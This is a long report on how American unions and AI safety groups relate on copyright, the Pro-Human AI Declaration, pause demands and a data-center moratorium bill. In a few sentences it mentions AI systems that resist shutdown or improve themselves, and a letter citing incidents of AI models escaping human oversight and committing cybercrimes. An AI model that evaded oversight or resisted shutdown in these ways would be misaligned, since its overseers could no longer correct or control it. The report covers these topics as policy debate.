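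The settlement also concerned pirated copies, so it does not establish that a company must pay to train on books it has bought. Authors are still pressing broader claims. Two professors sued Apple in October 2025 over the same collection of pirated books, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya lists a class action that three authors brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in June 2025. No court is known to have stopped a frontier developer from training a model, and no developer is known to have delayed a model because of copyright.

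Universal Music Group and Warner Music Group both sued the AI music generator Udio over copyright, then settled in late 2025 and agreed to work with it. Merlin, which negotiates for independent labels, made a deal with Udio in January 2026 that lets its members opt in to having their music used for training in return for payment. Universal was still suing Udio's rival Suno at that point, but Warner had settled with Suno. Some unions have also made licensing deals.

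The evidence therefore supports the second possibility, that a deal can satisfy the owners of creative work without limiting AI development. A deal may even help development, since a licensed company no longer has to worry about its data. The "Stealing Isn't Innovation" organizers present this as an advantage, saying licensing would keep America ahead.

People in AI safety have disagreed about whether they should want artists to win. Skeptics point out that limits on data don't restrict computing power or better algorithms, and that strict copyright rules could keep useful material from safety researchers. Ellen replies that creators want companies to ask permission first, as well as pay them. He says the creators he talks with would rather have no large models imitating their work, which is close to what many safety advocates want.

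That is true of some artists, such as the animators who signed the Annecy statement. PauseAI's proposed ban on training with copyrighted material would slow developers only while owners refused to license their work. Training a model takes a great deal of good writing, art and music, but no particular person's work is essential. If record companies and publishers license their catalogs, an illustrator who holds out protects her own pictures but doesn't slow developers.

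## What did unions sign in the Pro-Human AI Declaration?

Actors and musicians signed the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, but its press release named no union officers. Less than five months later, on March 4, 2026, the institute published the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Two American unions, SAG-AFTRA and the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), signed it. By signing, they endorsed a ban on superintelligence, apparently for the first time. The declaration's 33 principles contain very little about work and nothing about unions.

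### How the institute put it together

*Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026), an article in The Verge, gives the fullest account of the drafting. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and co-founder of the institute, courted possible signatories in person. AFT president Randi Weingarten told Nguyen that her side had spent "a lot of time talking to him" over several months. She said the two organizations had been "on parallel tracks for quite a while" because the AFT already had its own guardrails for AI in schools.

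The institute tested the idea at a smaller meeting in Manhattan, then invited about 90 people to a Marriott hotel in New Orleans. Nguyen puts the gathering in early January, but Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is dated January 26–28. Guests learned who else was attending only when they entered the room, where union representatives sat with church leaders and conservative academics. The meeting's rules bar participants from revealing who attended or who said what, so outsiders can't tell which unions sent people, or whether one of them proposed a principle on bargaining that was rejected. Weingarten could not attend but helped draft the document, whereas SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047 only after the legislature had passed it.

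The institute left AI companies out on purpose. In 2017 it drew up 23 principles for AI research at a conference in Asilomar, California, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed them. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's Futures Program, told Nguyen that whenever companies attend such events, their size and money eventually make their view dominant. The companies' absence probably made it easier for union leaders to take part. It also makes the agreement in New Orleans less surprising, since Nguyen describes the guests as already fed up with Big Tech.

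At least 94% of those present approved each principle in the text, so no more than about five of the 90 people withheld support from any one principle. Nguyen does not report whether the institute had set a threshold in advance or which proposals it dropped. Near-unanimity in a group like that also favors broad wording. A right for unions to veto new software at work would probably have lost the conservatives' support. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Steve Bannon's show *War Room*, was surprised by how quickly everyone agreed, but none of the examples he gave Nguyen concerned jobs. They were autonomous weapons, chatbots that exploit children's emotional attachment, and legal personhood for AI.

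### Who signed for labor

SAG-AFTRA, the AFT and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute are the three labor organizations on the institute's list of endorsers. The AFL-CIO itself did not sign. Nguyen's article originally reported that it had, based on information from the Future of Life Institute, but The Verge later corrected this, explaining that the Tech Institute is a separate entity. The corrected article still includes a "Screen Writers Guild", the old name of a predecessor of the Writers Guild of America. No writers' union is on the institute's list, so this is probably a mistake for SAG-AFTRA.

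The correction matters because the AFT and SAG-AFTRA together represent only about one in seven of the nearly 15 million workers in the AFL-CIO's unions. The AFT had 1.875 million members in September, according to AFT (2026), and SAG-AFTRA has about 160,000. The federation would also have signed on behalf of the building trades unions, none of which signed separately. SEIU and the food and commercial workers did not sign either, though both had supported SB 1047, so SAG-AFTRA is the only union that endorsed both the bill and the declaration.

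It is unclear why the federation stayed out. It did sign the Economic Policy Institute's letter on workers alongside safety groups, but that letter included no call for limits on what AI companies may build.

Besides SAG-AFTRA itself, the endorser list reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) includes the union's general counsel, Jeffrey Bennett, and at least six people who describe themselves as members of its national or Los Angeles boards. Frances Fisher and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who had both campaigned for SB 1047, also signed, as did a professional association of audiobook narrators.

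Of the five main safety organizations, the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI, Encode and PauseAI signed the declaration. The Center for AI Safety did not, though several of its staff signed as individuals. ControlAI's signature is the most surprising, because it deliberately campaigns only on superintelligence, and most of the 33 principles are about other issues.

### What the unions agreed to ban

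The declaration has five parts, covering human control, concentration of power, "the human experience", liberty and corporate accountability. The part on human control contains most of what safety advocates want:

- A prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".
- No systems designed so that they can copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction.
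- Review before development begins, by a body with real power to prohibit, for highly autonomous systems that people may not be able to control.
- An off-switch that lets human operators shut down powerful systems promptly.

The rule against self-improving systems may be stricter than the superintelligence ban, which has attracted the most attention. The rule has no end date and could apply to systems far short of superintelligence. The declaration does not define superintelligence, so the unions did not have to decide whether AI that matches people at a broad range of tasks would count. Sanders and Casar later decided that question in their bill.

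Tegmark offered workers a reason of their own to support the ban. According to a March 5 report in Dawn, he told reporters that companies wanted superintelligence, "which, by definition, can replace every human job". This is the common-cause argument again, but the ban would not stop a machine that could do only a voice actor's job.

The signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the principles. Project Liberty Institute, another signatory, attached a note saying that some of the liability provisions would need more work. The unions attached no reservations, but they have not had to act on the ban, and neither union is known to have endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill.

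### What it leaves out about work

The strongest language on jobs is in the preamble, which warns of a "race to replace" people as creators and caregivers and then "in most jobs and decision-making roles". The unions did not write the preamble; *Keep The Future Human* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's page for the New Orleans meeting, credits it to the institute alone.

The word "work", meaning employment, appears once in the principles themselves. Two principles bear directly on labor's concerns. "Shared Prosperity" calls for AI's economic benefits to reach people broadly. "Democratic Authority Over Major Transitions" requires democratic support for decisions about how AI transforms work, society and civic life, instead of "unilateral corporate or government decree". The table compares the declaration with the AFL-CIO's eight principles of October 2025.

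| What the AFL-CIO asks for | Closest principle in the declaration | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over AI, notice and support for displaced workers | Democratic support for major changes; shared prosperity | Unions, bargaining, notice, income support |
| Limits on surveillance and automated firing | Human power to override AI; rights over personal data | Any duty on employers |
| Consent and payment for training on creative work | A right to delete personal data from training sets | Copyright, consent in advance, payment |
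| Apprenticeships and joint training programs | None | All of it |
| A union voice in publicly funded research | None | All of it |
| Transparency, liability, freedom to override AI | Liability for developers and deployers; criminal penalties for some executives | Protection from retaliation |
| Rules for government purchasing | None | All of it |
| Civil rights and fair elections | Freedom of speech, religion and association | Discrimination, election interference |

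The declaration is tougher on liability than the unions' own list. The AFL-CIO wants significant financial penalties, and the declaration would add criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm or for prohibited products aimed at children.

The declaration doesn't mention the right to strike. Its closest provision says AI must not curtail freedom of association, which is also the basis of the right to organize in international labor law. A union lawyer could therefore argue that the provision covers an employer who uses AI to identify union supporters. But the declaration lists association alongside speech and religious practice, and it doesn't mention employers.

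An actor might get some use out of the data principle, because a recording of her voice is probably personal data and she could ask a company to delete it from a training set. A novelist's book is not personal data in the usual sense, and neither of them would be paid. Both would benefit a little from the rule that AI-generated material must be labeled if people could mistake it for human work.

"Democratic authority" could mean a lot or almost nothing for unions. A union could argue that a studio which replaces its background actors without asking anyone has acted by unilateral corporate decree, and that it should obviously have negotiated a contract instead. A legislator could argue just as reasonably that a vote in Congress settles the question for every workplace. Suppose a government, with voters' approval, let AI replace most teachers and taxed the AI companies to send everyone a check.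 That would satisfy both principles on work while leaving the AFT with hardly any members, and it is close to the outcome Kulveit and colleagues warn about.

The unions accepted little in the declaration because, by Weingarten's account, they needed allies. She told Nguyen that the AFT could have pushed for child safety alone, but that lawmakers would get nervous only if it joined with other unions, religious organizations and "allies on the other side of the aisle". In her view, a movement that wants to force the government to act starts with a statement of principles. The AFT also got several principles close to its work, including limits on AI that stunts children's development, although parents' groups wanted those too.

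Unions could pursue their bargaining demands elsewhere, such as in contracts and the letter the Economic Policy Institute organized, so they could treat the declaration as an addition to their own program instead of a replacement for it. The risk is that their own issues would come second. Javorsky kept hearing from the guests in New Orleans that there would be no "luxury of debating all of those other issues" if they got this one wrong, and those other issues include most of what union members pay dues for.

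### The poll

To show that the principles were popular beyond those at the New Orleans meeting, the institute commissioned a poll from Tavern Research. The firm surveyed 1,004 likely voters online on February 19 and 20, after the meeting and before publication. On each broad topic, respondents chose between two opposing statements.

| Topic | Chose the institute's position | Chose the alternative |
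|---|---|---|
| Overall approach to AI | 80% | 10% |
| Human control | 77% | 11% |
| Children and relationships | 73% | 15% |
| Companies' responsibility for harm | 72% | 15% |
| Preventing monopolies and sharing benefits | 69% | 16% |

When respondents rated individual principles, 69% agreed with the superintelligence ban and 9% disagreed. Among people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024, 73% preferred the institute's overall approach, compared with 89% of Kamala Harris's voters.

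The 70-point lead is far outside the poll's stated margin of 4.7 points, so sampling error is not the main problem here. A simple random sample of the same size, 1,004 people, would have a margin of about 3.1 points, so the weighting reduced the poll's precision to roughly that of 435 randomly chosen people.

The wording is a bigger problem. In the first question, the institute's side combined human control, limits on concentrated power, protection of children, privacy and corporate accountability. The other side offered fast progress, few rules and a market that decides what works. A respondent who wanted strict liability but no limits on chatbots for teenagers had to accept or reject the whole package. Neither statement mentioned the possible downsides of regulation, such as slower medical research or losing ground to China, which is the objection the institute's critics in Silicon Valley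 and the White House actually make. The individual principles had no opposing statements, and people tend to agree with reasonable-sounding sentences when they see no alternative.

The institute's press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), also misranks the poll results. It gives 83% support for keeping humanity in control as the highest figure and 77% for protecting children as the second highest, but the institute's report of the poll has 85% agreeing that humans should be able to override AI, and several other results above 77%.

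The broad finding is probably right anyway, since AP-NORC, which has no stake in the declaration, found similar support for human control in October. The bottom row of the table is the most relevant to unions, because sharing the benefits of AI is the closest the five questions came to an economic demand. That position won easily, but the question combined sharing with antitrust, so the result doesn't show how many voters want one without the other. The published results don't cover bargaining, layoffs or payment for creative work.

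### The advertisements

The institute had already launched an advertising campaign, "Protect What's Human," on February 9 in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, with a budget of up to $8 million. According to Dawn, the institute said it chose those states because people there were already feeling AI's economic effects. All five also had a Senate seat up for election in November.

As a charity, the institute cannot endorse candidates, so the ads could only promote its cause. The budget was several times what Guardrails Alliance spent on its first general-election ads, but less than 6% of what Leading the Future, the industry-backed super PAC, had raised by October. Hardin said the campaign was meant to take the debate "out of Washington and Silicon Valley". Nothing in the release indicates that the unions helped pay for or write it.

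### What the signatories did next

The Future of Life Institute's home page for the declaration still listed all three labor organizations in September. But SAG-AFTRA and the Tech Institute continued to work mainly on deepfakes and workplace rules, and most of the movement toward the safety advocates' position came from Weingarten.

At first Weingarten said little about catastrophe. Less than three weeks after the declaration came out, OpenAI posted *Building an AI-Ready Workforce* (2026), a conversation with her and Sean McGarvey, who leads the federation of building trades unions. At a labor event that spring with Bernie Sanders and AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler, she said "the human being" had to be in charge of society, "not a robot, and not a chatbot", AFT reported. On May 27 she told an audience that she was "not calling for a total ban on AI or a Chromebook bonfire", according to an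 AFT press release. The ten-point plan she presented that day, described in Chalkbeat's *Randi Weingarten backs crackdown on classroom technology, AI restrictions* (2026), included a "new gold standard for safety and privacy", but the standard was for products used in classrooms.

On September 15 the Future of Life Institute reconvened the coalition at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) describes it as an all-day event meant to make Congress move faster. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that several hundred people attended. Weingarten and Shuler both took part, although the AFL-CIO, which Shuler heads, had not signed the declaration. Sanders warned that AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs, and asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with China that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Bannon wanted executive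 action and said the United States must cut China off from American-made chips. Both wanted to slow AI down, but they had nearly opposite policies toward China, whose cooperation a treaty would need.

In March, Alan Minsky of the Progressive Democrats of America, who had been in New Orleans, told Nguyen that he couldn't foresee opposition to the declaration from the left or the right. But some opposition did come from the left. The World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026) called the assembly a "red-brown alliance", meaning one between socialists and fascists. It also attacked Weingarten for announcing, in the same week, an agreement on AI in schools with Microsoft, which helps fund the union's training academy. The site is hostile to union leaders in general, but its complaint that teachers never voted on the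 agreement raises a fair question about whom she speaks for.

On the day of the assembly, the AFT also asked federal regulators to investigate the AI industry's debts, which it called an "existential threat" to its members' retirement security. The next day, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) used "existential" in the safety advocates' sense, writing to senators that advanced AI posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". It asked for mandatory federal safety standards and independent audits. The Future of Life Institute and Encode signed the letter, but neither the AFT nor the AFL-CIO is among the organizations listed.

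Weingarten adopted the second meaning about a week later. VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’* (September 24) quotes her as saying that warnings of rogue AI agents that could "dominate and even extinguish humanity" were "no longer the stuff of science fiction". SAG-AFTRA's 2024 letter on SB 1047 had not gone that far.

She made a specific demand on December 1. Weingarten (2026), in *We Must Keep Humans in Control*, called for an immediate pause on developing and deploying frontier systems that pose "potentially catastrophic or existential risks". The pause would last until there were enforceable safeguards that someone independent had verified. She also wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own abilities with little or no human involvement. Her reasons were largely those of the safety advocates:

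1. AI is developing faster than people's ability to understand, control or govern it.
2. People inside the companies are among those giving the warnings.
3. Competition pushes companies to keep going, and their voluntary promises are not enough.
4. Some mistakes would be irreversible, so the safeguards have to come first.

The essay includes harm to workers' economic security as one of several harms of the race. The union president did not base her argument for a pause on layoffs, though that would have been the obvious argument for her to make.

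Her demand goes further than the declaration because the December pause would apply to systems that companies are working on now, whereas the declaration would ban something that nobody has yet built. The ban on recursive self-improvement departs less from the declaration, which already opposed systems designed to improve themselves autonomously. She also repeated her reassurance from May that she was not asking anyone to abandon AI or walk away from companies willing to accept binding safeguards.

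It is uncertain what changed Weingarten's mind between May and December. The institute may have influenced her, since she had spent months talking to Tegmark and her essay shares the declaration's vocabulary. But events that summer explain the change at least as well. The letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation cites incidents in which AI models escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes, along with accounts from several whistleblowers. Weingarten's emphasis on warnings from inside the companies fits these events and accounts better than it fits anything in the declaration.

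Unlike PauseAI, Weingarten gives no threshold for a pause in her essay and does not say who would decide that a system poses a potentially catastrophic risk. If developers made that decision, a company could avoid the pause by judging its own model safe, which is the kind of voluntary assurance she rejects.

It is also unclear how far the AFT stands behind its president's call for a pause. She wrote "I am calling for" a pause in her personal newsletter, though the essay's title identifies her as the union's president. The essay cites no vote by the union's members or its elected council. A resolution, or lobbying by AFT staff for a bill that contained a pause, would commit the union's 1.875 million members more clearly than her signature does.

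## Where do unions and safety advocates want opposite things?

Randi Weingarten asked in December 2026 for a pause on the most dangerous AI systems, but her union does not support a halt to building the data centers that run them. "At this point, we are deferring to the AFL-CIO," she had told reporters in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026). AI companies need data centers to train and operate their models, so stopping construction is one way to slow AI down, but it would also put union electricians, plumbers and ironworkers out of work.

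### The moratorium bill

On March 25, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to stop the construction of AI data centers until Congress regulates AI. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) covers any site that companies use to develop or run AI models at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI computing. Work on such a site could not "commence or proceed", so crews would have to stop work on half-finished buildings and could not start planned ones. The ban also covers upgrades to existing data centers.

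Congress could lift the moratorium only by saying so in a law, and only after it had passed laws that did all of the following:

- Required the government to review AI products before release, so that they did not threaten working families, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
- Prevented AI from displacing workers, and shared AI companies' wealth with the public.
- Set conditions for later data centers. They could not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, local communities could reject them, and they would have to create union jobs at prevailing wages.

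The bill would also ban exports of AI chips to countries without comparable laws.

Of the measures before Congress, this one links job loss to catastrophe most directly. Its findings quote Dario Amodei on white-collar jobs and Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI will "wipe us out". They also cite the 2023 pause letter and the call to prohibit superintelligence. According to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*, the measure appeals to a coalition because it would give local opponents of data centers a reprieve, and give unions and safety advocates leverage for the laws they want.

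The House announcement of the AI data center moratorium bill puts less emphasis on catastrophe than Sanders's announcement did. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24 with nine cosponsors. The summary in her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) refers to "long-term economic and social stability" where Sanders's announcement referred to "the future of humanity". The Philadelphia Inquirer judged the legislation all but certain to fail in *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers* (2026).

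### Why the building trades want the work

Data center spending hit a record $6.5 billion in July 2026 and accounted for all of that month's growth in nonresidential construction, Mills Rodrigo reports. Excluding data centers, private nonresidential construction spending in June was nearly 8% lower than a year earlier. Over two years, companies have spent more than $133 billion building them.

Data centers still account for only about 2.3% of construction spending nationally, by Bloomberg Law's figures, but the work is concentrated in a few places and trades. Levy (2026), in *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers*, reports union officials' estimates that data centers provide at least 40% of the hours worked by members of the building trades council in central Ohio, and at least half for Local 26 of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW),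 around Washington, D.C. A boilermakers' local in southwestern Pennsylvania had recruited no apprentices for four years while power plants closed, but it is now assembling a class of more than 200 because data centers need electricity.

Construction workers also have less security than their hourly pay suggests. When a project ends, they depend on the union to find them another, and if there is none, they live on unemployment benefits until those run out. A moratorium would hurt them immediately, while the protection it offers other workers would come later and depend on Congress.

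Mark McManus, who heads the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, defends working with the technology companies. If his union refused, he told Levy, "the data centers would still be getting built." That is a good argument against a boycott, since nonunion contractors would take the jobs, but a poor one against the bill, which would apply to those contractors too. A better argument against the bill would be that companies might build the same centers in another country, where American unions could neither staff them nor set conditions.

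Rob Bair, who leads Pennsylvania's building trades council, says towns should bargain with companies for changes to a project or millions of dollars for schools instead of giving "a blunt 'no'". But a community gets more from bargaining if it can credibly refuse, and the unions have been working to make refusal harder. They lobbied against a statewide moratorium in Maine, which the governor later vetoed, and against ending the sales tax exemption that helped make Virginia the world's biggest data center market. They also opposed proposed standards in Illinois, including one that would have required data centers to supply their own energy.

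In May the IBEW asked all of its roughly 900,000 members to urge Congress to oppose any ban on data centers. Some construction unions are threatening to withhold campaign support from politicians who oppose the projects, according to Business Report's *Data centers face backlash, but unions are fighting for the jobs*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal article.

### What the AFL-CIO decided

The AFL-CIO had to find a position that both the IBEW and the nurses could accept. At its convention in Minneapolis in June 2026, it passed *Resolution 7* (2026), which demands that companies build, operate and maintain data centers with union labor. The resolution also calls on them to pay a fair share of taxes, energy and water costs and to be open about their operations, but it does not call for a moratorium.

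Chrissy Lynch, president of the Massachusetts AFL-CIO, told Axios that "we can build data centers responsibly" and that hospitals and universities need them (*Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections*, 2026). AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler had already called the conflict between workers and the environment "a false choice". She may be right about water and electricity bills, which regulation can reduce. Her claim is less convincing when applied to AI itself, because a data center built by one union under excellent conditions can still run the software that replaces another union's members.

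Two unions have gone further and formally backed the Sanders bill. One is National Nurses United, whose co-president Jamie Brown called the growth of data centers a public health, environmental and workers' rights crisis. The other is the American Association of University Professors, although its affiliate, the AFT, has not backed the bill. It is less clear whether the flight attendants' union has. Its president, Sara Nelson, said "we got to slow down", but Bloomberg Law reported in June that the union had not formally endorsed the bill. In August, *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) listed the union as a backer. The union may have endorsed the bill in between, or Arria may have mistaken Nelson's view for the union's position.

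Union officials have disagreed publicly over data centers. Don Slaiman, political coordinator of IBEW Local 26, wrote in The New York Times that people should support data centers if they want to keep using Instagram, Waze, online banking and AI chatbots. Tyler Turner, president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union, replied in The Guardian in September that labor must unite against building them because of the technology they make possible.

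Slaiman has a point about the range of services. AI made up only about a quarter of data center workloads in 2025, according to Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, and the bill's definition would catch some ordinary cloud facilities. But existing data centers would stay open, so nobody would lose online banking under a moratorium. His stronger argument is that the boom has given his local longer hours and hundreds of new apprentices. Turner is also representing members' interests, since they work in offices, where forecasters expect some of the heaviest job losses.

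Public opinion favors Turner. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) cites University of Pennsylvania surveys in which opposition to local data centers rose from 49% in March to 61% in July. New York's governor imposed the first statewide moratorium that month. Mills Rodrigo argues that American labor cannot use this anger unless its unions agree or its leaders defy some of the most powerful unions.

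### Which safety groups back a moratorium?

ControlAI rejects it. Leahy and Alfour, in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, give the group's reasons:

1. The worst danger comes from superintelligence, and a ban on new American buildings does not forbid anyone from developing it.
2. Companies that could not build would put their money into better algorithms, the data centers they already have, or sites abroad.
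3. China would carry on.
4. So the United States would weaken itself economically and militarily without removing the danger.

For the second step, they compare the cost of training GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, which may have been about $43,000, with the $73 it takes to train an equivalent today. That is a 589-fold fall, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. If companies kept up that pace with a fixed stock of computers, they could still train steadily better models. But the figure probably overstates the progress they could make under a moratorium, because part of the fall came from better chips, and the bill would stop companies from upgrading their chips.

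This shows that a moratorium would not stop AI, but Sanders presents it as a way to slow AI while Congress writes rules. The objection about other countries is more serious, and his bill tries to meet it by withholding chips from countries without similar laws. Nat Purser, a policy advocate who shares many of his worries about AI, replies in Asterisk that long-lasting export controls push countries such as China to develop their own chips. She adds that when Singapore paused new data centers between 2019 and 2022, construction continued elsewhere in the region.

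Purser also thinks the bill tries to do too much. Even after a government adopted strict tests for frontier models, it would still have to settle electricity prices, subsidies and local vetoes before anyone could build again. These extra conditions suit advocates who want a long halt, but they make the tests less likely to happen, which is a drawback for advocates who mainly want the tests.

Other safety advocates see the bill as a way to gain allies. At the "Stop the AI Race" march in San Francisco four days before the announcement, which drew about 200 people, organizers were pleased to have "Bernie on our side". The LessWrong post *Why not take the AI fight to the ground* doesn't support a moratorium as good policy but says parts of one could be tolerable if they strengthened the opposition to AI and gave safety advocates a stake in it. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation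 used the bill as a warning, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer that "plan B is Bernie at the moment" if the White House fails to get its light rules through.

| Organization | Position on a federal moratorium |
|---|---|
| National Nurses United; American Association of University Professors | Support it |
| Association of Flight Attendants | President wants a slowdown; reports differ on a formal endorsement |
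| AFT | Does not support it |
| AFL-CIO | Wants union labor and fair payment for energy and water; its resolution does not ask for a moratorium |
| IBEW and the building trades | Oppose it |
| ControlAI | Opposes it |
| Future of Life Institute, Center for AI Safety, Encode, PauseAI | No known endorsement |
| AI Now Institute, which is not a safety group | Supports it |

So ControlAI and the electricians agree in their stated positions, and the nurses' position is closer than either to that of the San Francisco marchers. But ControlAI and the electricians would probably disagree if ControlAI's proposals were adopted. Leahy and Alfour want international agreements to monitor the ingredients of superintelligence, including computing power, and suggest export controls against countries that build data centers "above a certain level". PauseAI's treaty would require an international agency's approval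 for large training runs. Either plan would give investors less reason to fund the largest sites, which employ the most electricians. The trades would lose some of this work, but data centers that run existing models would remain.

### Taking AI companies' money

Two weeks before Sanders announced his bill, Sean McGarvey of North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), an alliance of 14 unions with more than 3 million members, announced a partnership with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The two organizations will expand apprenticeships together, and OpenAI will support a nonprofit that recruits people into the trades. According to NABTU (2026), the agreement also covers "policy development" and "project entitlement" (getting permission to build). An alliance official told Bloomberg Law that companies find it "helpful to have us in the room" when they deal with local communities.

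In April the unions announced a labor agreement for the Michigan campus that Oracle and OpenAI are building. The same month, Axios' *Microsoft partners with construction unions on AI boom* (2026) reported that Microsoft and the alliance would offer free AI courses to skilled trades workers.

These unions have the most power to slow frontier AI, but also the strongest reasons not to. McManus says his members work on more than 90% of American data center projects, so a strike could delay the buildings that frontier models need. Actors and writers have no such power. *Labor Must Lead Fight Against AI Bosses* (2026), an article in the communist newspaper Workers Vanguard, describes "tremendous potential leverage" for workers to take control of the technology. The leverage is smaller than 90% suggests, because a project counts even if only one plumber on it is a member. The data center workforce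 is probably about one-third union, like commercial construction in general. Labor agreements on big projects also usually bar strikes until the work is finished.

Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic fund the American Federation of Teachers' $23 million academy, announced in July 2025, which trains teachers to use AI. Teachers already face pupils who use chatbots, and an academy run by their union can teach them when to refuse a tool as well as how to use one. The objection is that the companies gain customers and respectability, and that the union may hesitate to criticize its funders.

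Weingarten demanded a pause that would directly affect the three companies that pay for the academy, so their money did not stop her from demanding it. The money may still have influenced smaller choices, such as how the training compares products. The simpler explanation for her refusal to back the data center moratorium is that, as she said, she was deferring to her union's federation, which also includes the building trades.

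SAG-AFTRA's deals are with smaller firms that copy voices. In January 2024 it agreed terms with Replica Studios for digital copies of members' voices in video games, and that August it did the same with Narrativ for audio advertisements. The agreements require the companies to get performers' consent and pay them. Like McManus, the union reasons that companies will sell synthetic voices anyway, so members should be able to earn from them on decent terms. But an actor who licenses her voice may take work from a colleague who refused. After the first deal, several voice actors complained that the union had not consulted them.

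Safety advocates cannot easily criticize unions for any of this. Public First Action, another group that Carson runs, received $20 million from Anthropic, nearly as much as the teachers' academy's whole budget, though Encode refuses money from AI companies. Whether an organization's income grows with AI matters more than whether it accepts such money. The building trades' income depends on how many data centers companies build. Teachers' dues fund the AFT, which would survive losing the academy. SAG-AFTRA is in between, because some of its members now earn a little from synthetic voices while many more compete with those voices.

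### Better terms or a halt

Hollywood's 2026 contracts are the most detailed example of bargaining over AI. They keep most of the 2023 rules and add the "significant additional value" test for synthetic performers and the duty to notify the writers' guild about licenses for AI training.

More than 91% of the SAG-AFTRA members who voted approved their contract. A member who mainly fears that a studio will replace her may think the contract settles that question until 2030. But neither that contract nor the writers' contract limits how capable an AI company's models may become, and the writers' notice rule was written on the assumption that studios will keep supplying material to train them.

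A union with a good contract still has reason to care about frontier models, partly because the contract binds only the companies that signed it. Suppose union productions give actors 100,000 days of work a year at $1,000 a day, and the contract guarantees full pay for every day a studio uses a replica instead. Then companies that never signed use better video models to make films without actors, and take a fifth of the audience. If union productions shrink in proportion, actors lose 20,000 days of work and $20 million a year, even though nobody has broken the contract.

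The contract's protection may also weaken as models improve. A synthetic performer that moves stiffly would have difficulty meeting the "significant additional value" standard today, but one that can play any role in any language might meet it easily in 2029. An actor who wants the clause to keep protecting her has a reason to want slower AI progress, even if she never thinks about extinction.

Contracts can also give unions a reason to oppose safety advocates. Writers and performers who earn money from AI licensing would lose income if AI development halted, so their unions could end up defending the industry that pays them, as the building trades do now. That has not happened in Hollywood, where licensing income is still small compared with ordinary pay.

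SAG-AFTRA's history suggests that bargaining and limits on AI can go together. Nine months after its members ratified their first AI protections, the union backed SB 1047, though that bill called for testing and shutdown rules, not a halt. The union went further by signing the Pro-Human AI Declaration, but no contract depends on that.

Other unions ask for terms that would keep a person in the job whatever the technology can do. Sean O'Brien, president of the Teamsters, wants the federal government to require a safety driver in every robotaxi. Under that rule, a company could keep improving its driving software but could not use the software to get rid of the driver. This may be better for workers than a pause, which would be temporary.

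Another advantage of bargaining is that a union can tell whether it has won. Brian Merchant, who writes about technology and labor, told Understanding AI that one of labor's great challenges is turning worry about AI into a movement with "clearly defined goals and win conditions". He doubted that the head of the AFL-CIO could say clearly what the federation wanted from AI policy. That seems a little harsh, since the federation has eight principles, but they are harder to campaign on than PauseAI's one.

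### Bosses or machines

In April 2026 Sanders held a press conference with Shuler, Weingarten, Brown, Nelson and Shawn Fain, the president of the United Auto Workers. Sanders said the richest people on earth want to "replace human workers". Shuler called the race to advance AI without protections "reckless and dangerous". According to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows*, Fain complained that "a handful of billionaires want all the profits" and said the working class had to get its fair share. He has also been pressing for a 32-hour week.

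Sanders was gathering support for his moratorium, but Brown and Nelson were the only union leaders there who explicitly favored a slowdown. Fain wanted workers to get a share of AI's profits and a shorter week paid for by higher productivity, which are possible only if companies keep using AI. He was arguing about how to divide the gains, while PauseAI doubts that people will survive to receive them.

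Many unionists also doubt that AI is as powerful as its makers say. The AFL-CIO's resolution accuses technology billionaires of promoting "false, utopian visions" based on technologies that are "often fundamentally flawed". Brown objects to hospitals using untested systems in place of nurses' judgment. Safety advocates worry less about such flaws and mostly fear AI that works very well.

Unions can reasonably say that AI does poor work while safety advocates warn that it is becoming dangerously capable, because an employer may use a poor system if it is cheap, and a model can be excellent at one task and unreliable at another. But unions that rest their case on AI's failures will find it harder to make as the systems improve. Leahy and Alfour describe one Anthropic model as already superhuman at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. A nurse's objection to being replaced should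 therefore hold even if the software can do her job well.

The labor left takes the argument about power furthest. Workers Vanguard, the paper of a small Trotskyist organization, argues that a society run by workers would use AI to shorten the working day, while employers use it to fire people and make the rest work harder. It treats the warning that "AI may kill us" as a way for Altman, Musk and Anthropic to persuade the public that their companies are "too dangerous to fail" and that experts like themselves should be in control. It notes that AI executives who recently proposed a slowdown also asked for tighter export restrictions on China.

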